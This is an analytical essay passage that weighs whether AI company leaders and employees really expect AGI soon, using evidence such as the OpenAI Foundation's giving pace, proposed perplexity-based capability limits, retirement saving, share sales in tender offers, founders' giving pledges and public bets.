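The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has much more money than the Superalignment team asked for. After the October 2025 restructuring, the foundation owned shares worth about $130 billion. It promised to give $25 billion to causes including medical research and "AI resilience" (protection against harm AI might do), but set no deadline. In March 2026 it said it would spend at least $1 billion over the next year.

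$1 billion a year is less than 1% of the Foundation's assets. US law requires most private foundations to pay out about 5% a year, a useful comparison even though the rule doesn't cover every kind of charity. At $1 billion a year, the Foundation would take 25 years to give away the $25 billion. Critics argue that this pace makes no sense for an organization whose company expects AGI within a few years, because by the time the money is spent it will be too late to prepare.

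The obvious reply is that the Foundation's shares should soon be worth far more. If AGI would multiply their value by five, the Foundation should give a dollar away today only when that would do more than five times as much good as a dollar given after AGI.

Waiting may well be right for medical research, because the Foundation would have five times as much money later and AGI might make each dollar go further by doing the research itself. Waiting makes no sense for work that has to be finished before AGI arrives, such as testing ways to control it or strengthening defenses against AI-designed viruses. If AGI causes a catastrophe, the money the Foundation held back will be worthless. A funder that expects AGI soon should therefore give slowly to medicine and very quickly to AI resilience, so the Foundation's spending on resilience by the end of 2027 will be a better test of whether it expects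 AGI soon than its total giving.

The Foundation also has two practical excuses, but neither seems strong enough. Its shares in a private company are harder to spend than cash, but investors bought $122 billion of OpenAI's shares in March, so the Foundation could probably have sold another $6.5 billion, or 5% of its holding. It also needs staff who can tell good projects from bad ones, but it could have given money to existing safety groups while it hired them.

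If 45% of boards that expected AGI soon would have started this slowly, and 70% of other boards would have, an observer should lower their confidence that the Foundation's board expects AGI soon from 50% to 39%. This estimate is about the board as a whole, not Altman, who is one of its eight directors. The others have said much less about timelines, and some may not share his.

### Limits on how smart AI may become

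Altman and Brockman proposed limits on AI's abilities on November 30, 2026, that could loosen as safety methods improved. They describe such limits in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* as a way to preserve human freedom while AI keeps improving.

They want to measure progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about what comes next in a text, so lower is better. A model that typically gives the correct next word a 25% chance has a perplexity of 4, and one that gives it a 50% chance has a perplexity of 2. Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, which is a modest disclosure.

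The rest is only talk so far. OpenAI hasn't given up anything by making the proposal, which, as Constantin points out, doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't.

Someone who privately thought superintelligence was 20 years away would also give up less by agreeing to limit it than someone who thought it was near. A company that has fallen behind has another reason to favor limits, since they would apply to its rivals. On the other hand, the post may encourage governments to write binding rules, and a leader who thought the subject was hype might not want to take that risk. If 75% of sincere leaders and 65% of insincere ones would have signed the post, an observer who was 50% confident that a leader was sincere should become only 54% confident after seeing the leader sign.

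Altman and Brockman do point to one sacrifice, the September pause, which they say came "at a real competitive cost". The pause counts for more than the post because it was an action, but it should be counted only once. Anthropic's position is similar. Mowshowitz concludes from its prospectus that it will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does. Both companies can argue that stopping alone would only give the lead to a less careful competitor. That argument is stronger for someone who expects AGI soon, because a company that stopped would have less time to catch up.

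OpenAI could turn its proposal into a costly signal on its own. It could name a perplexity score that its next model won't beat until an outside auditor has approved its safeguards, and promise to pay a large penalty if it breaks the rule. A company that thought superintelligence was decades away might still do this for publicity, but only if it set the limit far beyond anything it expected to build soon. Outsiders could therefore infer a good deal from the limit about what OpenAI expects its next few models to be able to do.

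## What AI company staff do with their own money

Employees' decisions about their own money might be cleaner evidence of belief than anything a company does. An employee who stops saving for retirement or refuses to sell shares bears the whole loss if AGI comes late, and nobody else has to approve the decision. If OpenAI paid a penalty for breaking a safety promise, by contrast, much of the money would come from its investors. However, employees' decisions are mostly evidence about the staff, who may not agree with their chief executives.

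### People who have stopped saving

Trenton Bricken, a researcher at Anthropic, told Patel in 2025 that he had canceled his contributions to his 401(k), the retirement account many American employers offer. He found it hard to imagine leaving the money there until he was 60, when the world would look so different. He also disliked being unable to pick specific investments. He said he might start contributing again. His colleague Sholto Douglas said he hadn't really changed how he lived and just worked all the time.

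The best-known people to have stopped saving are employees of nonprofits that warn about AI. Nate Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make advanced AI behave as its makers intend. He still has a 401(k) from his time at Google but hasn't paid into it for about ten years, according to *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, 2026). He thinks it is more likely than not that humanity has less than a decade left.

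Soares doubts that he will live to need the money. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, gave a different reason in Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023). He thought a catastrophe such as an AI-enabled war was fairly likely in the longer term, and he wanted to be able to get to his money if one came.

Musk expects money to become unnecessary. In January 2026 he told podcast listeners not to worry about "squirreling money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*). He said AI would surpass the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, and that AI and robots would eventually let everyone have whatever they wanted. Olivia Mitchell, a professor at the Wharton School, considers this advice risky (Pension Research Council, 2026, *Why Optimism Isn’t a Retirement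 Strategy*). Schrager (2026), in *Musk Is Wrong About AI and Retirement*, calls herself an AI optimist but says AI can't suspend the basic laws of economics.

The advice carries no risk for Musk, who is the richest person in the world and will never need a pension. His own behavior doesn't fit it well. In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay package that could give him about $1 trillion in shares over ten years, by which time he thinks money may not matter. He said he wanted the votes that come with the shares. That is plausible, but it means he expects ownership to matter for at least another decade.

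### How much a believer should save

Someone who thinks money will probably be useless later should still save some of it. Suppose a person is dividing a sum between spending now and spending in retirement, and each doubling of spending adds the same amount to their well-being. Economists call this log utility. If p is the chance that money will still matter when they retire, and s is the share they save, then the last dollar is worth 1 ÷ (1 − s) to them if they spend it now and p ÷ s if they save it. The two are equal when the share saved is

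p ÷ (1 + p)

With log utility, the return on savings doesn't affect how much to save. A higher return makes each saved dollar more useful but also means that fewer are needed, and these effects cancel out.

The essay *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* proposes a simpler rule, in which people estimate the chance that AI won't have transformed the world by the time they retire, then save that fraction of what they would normally save. The table compares the two methods.

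| Chance that money will matter | Share saved with log utility | Share saved under the simpler rule |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 20% | 17% | 10% |
| 10% | 9% | 5% |

The essay concedes that people may need to save somewhat more than its rule suggests. The table supports this, since it shows that someone who thinks there is only a 10% chance that money will matter should still save almost a fifth as much as someone who is certain that it will.

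This makes saving a poor test of sincerity. If Soares thought money had a 20% chance of mattering when he retires, he should save about a third as much as someone without such worries. Saving nothing suggests that he puts the chance near zero or has a better use for the money now.

In *Has anyone here stopped saving for retirement?*, a November post on the forum LessWrong, Annapurna (2026) asked whether the recent shift to shorter timelines had led anyone to stop. Two people replied, and both were against stopping. One wrote that someone with an 80% chance of dying within two years would still need money for a whole life in the other 20% of cases. In *Rational retirement plans*, a writer who is very unsure what AI will do saves mainly because it gives them "a sense of normalcy", and says that saving has no large downside.

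Some people expect AGI to make savings more important. *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that companies will need to pay fewer people once data centers and software can do the work. People who live on wages might then lose their income, while those who own assets would keep theirs. Someone who expects AI to take their job in three years might reasonably save more of their pay than a colleague who expects a 30-year career, because they have less time to save. A contributor to *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* thinks savings would go further because goods would become much cheaper, but that most readers don't have time to save enough to live on.

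### Should a believer use a retirement account?

The programmer Jeff Kaufman argued in 2024 that American retirement accounts are usually a good choice even for people who expect AGI soon. The accounts reduce a saver's taxes, but the government usually charges a 10% penalty on money withdrawn before the age of 59½, and a 30-year-old who expects AGI by 2029 may want the money long before then. Kaufman said that people can withdraw the money early in more ways than they realize, and that courts and creditors often can't take it. He also thought that even someone with strong views about AI has a large enough chance of reaching an ordinary old age to plan for one.

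Kaufman's main example was the Roth 401(k), which savers fund with after-tax money and can withdraw from tax-free starting at age 59½. A critic objected that this could badly hurt someone who was right about AGI. If an employee in the top tax bracket invests $100,000 and it grows to $1 million, she keeps all of it if she waits until 59½. If she withdraws it early, she owes 37% income tax and a 10% penalty on the $900,000 gain, leaving her $577,000. In an ordinary investment account, she would owe 23.8% on the gain whenever she sold, and keep $786,000. The Roth account is better on average only if she has at least a 49% chance of leaving the money in until 59½.

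Kaufman replied that the loss is small for people with lower tax rates and more modest gains. Another commenter doubted that anyone whose account had grown so much would need to withdraw it all at once, although someone who wanted to give the money away before AGI might. The critic expected an explosion in AI's abilities well before turning 59½ but still favored a retirement account, the traditional 401(k), which savers pay into before tax and can use early at lower cost.

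An employee whose company matches her 401(k) contributions dollar for dollar has even less reason to stop contributing. In the top tax bracket, $1 of pay is worth 63 cents after tax. If she puts that dollar in a traditional 401(k) instead and her employer adds another, she could leave the company, withdraw both, pay the tax and the early-withdrawal penalty, and have $1.06.

Canceling contributions is still fairly good evidence of belief. Bricken didn't risk much, since the law let employees contribute only $23,500 of their pay in 2025. But a doubter would have little reason to cancel, and one researcher's retirement savings wouldn't attract investors to Anthropic. If 15% of staff who expect AGI soon would cancel, compared with 3% of other staff, an observer who was 50% confident that Bricken expects AGI soon should become 83% confident. Learning that Douglas had changed little should lower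 the observer's confidence that he expects AGI soon only from 50% to 47%, because most believers wouldn't change much either.

### Selling shares to investors

For most AI company staff, what to do with their shares is a much bigger decision than what to do with a retirement account. Employees of a private company usually can't sell shares whenever they like, but OpenAI and Anthropic have arranged tender offers, in which staff can sell at a set price.

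| Company | Date | Valuation | Size | What staff did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025 | $61.5 billion | – | Longer-serving staff could reportedly sell up to a fifth of their shares |
| OpenAI | October 2025 | $500 billion | Up to $10.3 billion | Sold $6.6 billion |
| Anthropic | Early 2026 | $350 billion | $6 billion | Many declined to sell |

By June 2026, staff at the two companies had cashed out $14 billion, according to Wilson (2026), in *AI liquidity*.

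OpenAI's staff sold about 64% of what the company would let them sell. Anthropic was planning its 2026 tender by February, when Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) described it. *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T* (Smalera, 2026) reports that within days of the tender's close, Anthropic announced that its annual revenue rate had passed $30 billion. Within a month, the shares employees had kept were worth about three times the tender price on Forge Global, a marketplace for shares in private companies.

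Later valuations supported this marketplace price, though a price based on a few shares can mislead. Anthropic raised money at a valuation of $965 billion in late May and listed at about $1.1 trillion. Each $1 of shares sold in the tender would have been worth roughly $2.50 at the listing price, after allowing for the new shares Anthropic issued in between. An employee with $4 million of shares who sold half would have ended up with about $7 million, compared with $10 million for one who sold nothing.

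That doesn't mean the seller doubted Anthropic. Suppose an employee thinks there is a 60% chance that the shares will triple and a 40% chance that they will lose 80% of their value. On average each dollar of shares would become $1.88, an expected gain of 88%. If the employee has log utility and can keep the rest of their money somewhere safe, the best fraction of wealth to hold in the shares, f, is the one that maximizes

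0.6 × ln(1 + 2f) + 0.4 × ln(1 − 0.8f)

The answer is to hold 55% of one's wealth in the shares. Someone who started with 95% should therefore sell more than two-fifths of their shares, even though they expect those shares to rise a lot in value.

| Chance that the shares triple | Expected gain | Best share of wealth to keep in them |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 32% | 20% |
| 60% | 88% | 55% |
| 80% | 144% | 90% |
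| 86% or more | At least 160% | 100% |

A larger possible gain changes this less than one might expect. If the shares had the same 60% chance of rising tenfold instead of tripling, the employee should keep 71% of their wealth in them. However large the gain, that figure should never exceed 75%, because there is still a 40% chance that the shares will lose most of their value.

Jonny Jonson, a financial adviser whose clients include AI company employees, describes much the same reasoning in *AI's entry-level hiring nightmare is another gift to boomers' retirement plans* (Gioino, 2026). Some employees have paper gains of 20 times or more, and selling lets them pay off a house and still keep some shares. Those who joined later worry that a single company will win the whole market. Their salary and career already depend on their employer, so if it fails they could lose their job and their savings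 together.

For people who expect AGI, though, shares can also be insurance. If AGI takes over their work, their pay may stop just as their shares rise sharply. They therefore have a reason to hold more shares than they would under Jonson's advice.

Refusing to sell shares is stronger evidence about an employee's AGI timeline than selling them. In the example, an employee who keeps 95% of their wealth in the shares should be at least 83% confident that the shares will triple. If 80% of staff who expect AGI soon would sell some shares in a tender offer, and 90% of other staff would, then an observer who is 50% confident that an employee expects AGI soon should lower that to 47% if the employee sells and raise it to 67% if the employee refuses.

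But the Anthropic employees who refused to sell may have had reasons that had little to do with AGI. They could probably see before the public could that revenue was growing very fast, and a programming tool that more than triples its sales in a few months is a good reason to keep shares. Some may also have preferred to wait for the stock market listing, or to give their shares to charity.

### What the founders have promised to give away

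Anthropic's seven founders each kept about 99% of their shares when the company listed in November, far more than the example recommends. But log utility is a poor guide for people this rich. The $280 million each received will pay for almost any life they might want, so they can afford to risk the rest.

Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all seven founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. At late November's share price, the pledges total around $110 billion and would leave each founder with about $4 billion. The founders sold about 1.4% of their shares, which equals about 7% of the wealth they intend to keep.

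People who plan to give their money away have less reason to avoid financial risk. A second billion dollars does little for a founder's own comfort, but it could buy nearly as many vaccines as the first. So a founder who meant to honor the pledge might keep almost all their shares without being especially sure that AGI is coming.

The pledge is weak evidence that the founders expect AGI to make money unimportant. Someone who expects this gives up little by promising to donate later, while someone who doubts it gives up billions, but many rich people who have nothing to do with AI have made similar pledges. In 2024, Altman signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by wealthy people to give away at least half of their fortunes. As with the OpenAI Foundation, the speed at which the founders fund work that has to be finished before AGI would be more informative.

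Altman has much less at stake in his own company than Amodei does. OpenAI gave him no shares when it restructured in October 2025, and he had previously held only a small interest through investment funds. He would therefore lose little directly if his AGI date proved wrong and OpenAI's value fell, though he also has less to gain from exaggerating. In 2023 he said he had put all his readily available money into two other companies: $375 million into Helion, which is trying to generate electricity from nuclear fusion, and $180 million into Retro Biosciences, which aims to add ten years to healthy human life. AGI could make both far more valuable, because it would need huge amounts of electricity and could speed up medical research. But rich technologists were investing in fusion and longevity long before they talked about AGI in 2026.

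### Betting on AGI

Leopold Aschenbrenner has made the largest explicit bet. OpenAI fired him in April 2024, and two months later he published an essay arguing that AGI by 2027 was strikingly plausible. He then started a hedge fund, named Situational Awareness after the essay, to buy shares in companies that should benefit, such as chipmakers and power suppliers. By mid-2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion and had gained 47% after fees in six months, compared with about 6% for the US stock market.

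Aschenbrenner has said that almost all of his own money is in the fund, which is good evidence that he means what he writes. But most of the money at risk belongs to his investors. A typical hedge fund manager takes 20% of the profits and doesn't repay losses, so a manager with doubts could still find the business attractive. The fund's profits are weak evidence that he is right about AGI, since anyone who expected ordinary demand for AI to keep growing could have bought the same shares.

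Early in 2024, while he worked at OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2026 at about 45%. He resigned that spring because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it. Kokotajlo refused, even though he believed he would forfeit shares worth about $1.7 million, roughly 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the requirement after a public outcry, and he kept the shares.

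If 10% of staff who sincerely expected AGI soon would have done this, and 1% of others, an observer who was 50% confident that Kokotajlo was sincere should become 91% confident. Few other actions in the industry are such strong evidence. But he might have made the same choice if he had thought AGI was 15 years away and very dangerous, so it is stronger evidence that he feared AGI than that he expected it soon.

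A public wager can be more precise, because the two sides have to agree on a date and on what counts as winning.

| People betting | Made in | The believer wins if | Stakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil against Mitch Kapor | 2002 | A computer passes a strict conversation test by 2029 | $10,000 each, for charity |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky against Bryan Caplan | 2017 | AI with the wrong goals ends the world before 2030 | Caplan paid $100 at once. Yudkowsky owes $200, adjusted for inflation, if he loses |
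| Miles Brundage against Gary Marcus | December 2024 | AI can do at least eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Brundage risks $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, for charity |

Kurzweil, an inventor, has worked at Google since 2012, and Brundage had left OpenAI two months before making his bet. Brundage accepted the worst odds of the three believers, risking $20,000 to win $2,000. Someone who cared only about the money should take that bet only if they are more than about 91% confident of winning. But Brundage might have taken it with less confidence, for the attention and because his losses would go to a good cause.

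These bets avoid arguments over what counts as AGI by defining something narrower. Kurzweil and Kapor agreed that three judges would each question a computer and three people, spending two hours with each. Brundage and Marcus listed tasks such as writing books worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, though they still need a panel to judge the books. A bet on "AGI" alone would be almost impossible to settle, because Huang already thinks it has arrived and Hassabis would require a system that could rediscover general relativity.

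Someone who expects AGI soon may also gain little from winning a bet on it. Suppose he bets $1,000 at even odds that AGI will arrive by the end of 2028, but thinks a dollar will be worth only 20 cents to him after AGI. He would win the equivalent of $200 or lose $1,000, so he should bet only if he is at least 83% confident. If he expects AGI to kill everyone, he should never take a bet that pays him afterward.

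Caplan, an economist, solved this problem by paying first. Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, could spend the $100 immediately and will have to pay back $200 only if the world survives. The bet works like a 13-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation. If Yudkowsky could have borrowed elsewhere at 3%, the deal was worth taking only if he thought extinction by 2030 was at least 27% likely. If he could have borrowed only at 6%, it was a good deal even with no risk of extinction. With only $100 at stake, he probably bet more for fun than for financial reasons, and he joked that he wanted to take advantage of Caplan's remarkable record of winning bets.

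In 2024, Musk predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the industry, offered to bet him $1 million that he was wrong, and an entrepreneur raised the offer to $10 million. Musk didn't accept, and would have lost if he had. Given his fortune at the time, $10 million was like $50 to a person with $1 million, so the winnings couldn't have tempted him, and his silence is only slight evidence that he doubted his forecast.

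Employees of AI companies have a better reason not to bet. Someone with $5 million of Anthropic shares already has a large stake in AI's progress, so a $1,000 bet with a stranger would add almost nothing.

### The people nobody quotes

Of the people named here who have stopped saving, only Bricken worked at an AI company when he talked about it. OpenAI and Anthropic together had roughly 13,000 employees by late 2026 if OpenAI met its hiring plan. If 1% of them had stopped saving for retirement, journalists could interview about 130 such people and would have little reason to write about the other 99%.

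People who leave AI companies can describe what their former colleagues believe. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours, which publishes career advice and interviews, that what leaders say might well be marketing but many researchers at the companies believe it. According to Gioino, Jacob Coxon, who quit Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Both men knew these researchers well, but people who resign over AI's dangers may have had unusually worried friends at work.

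Staff who believe their leaders' AGI timelines may want more money as a result. An interview introduced by Qureshi describes researchers who want to secure their own future in case AI creates a "permanent underclass" of people whose work nobody needs. Someone with that fear might save hard, keep their shares and take the best-paid job they could find, just as an ambitious colleague with no interest in AGI would.

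The tender offers are less vulnerable to this problem because their totals include everyone who sold, not just those who gave interviews. But a total doesn't show whether everyone sold a little or half the staff sold as much as they could. An anonymous survey could show this if it covered how much of their stock employees had sold when they had the chance, and whether they had changed their retirement saving since joining. The survey should also include programmers of similar age and pay at companies that aren't trying to build AGI, since plenty of well-paid people in their twenties don't save for retirement, whatever they think about AI.
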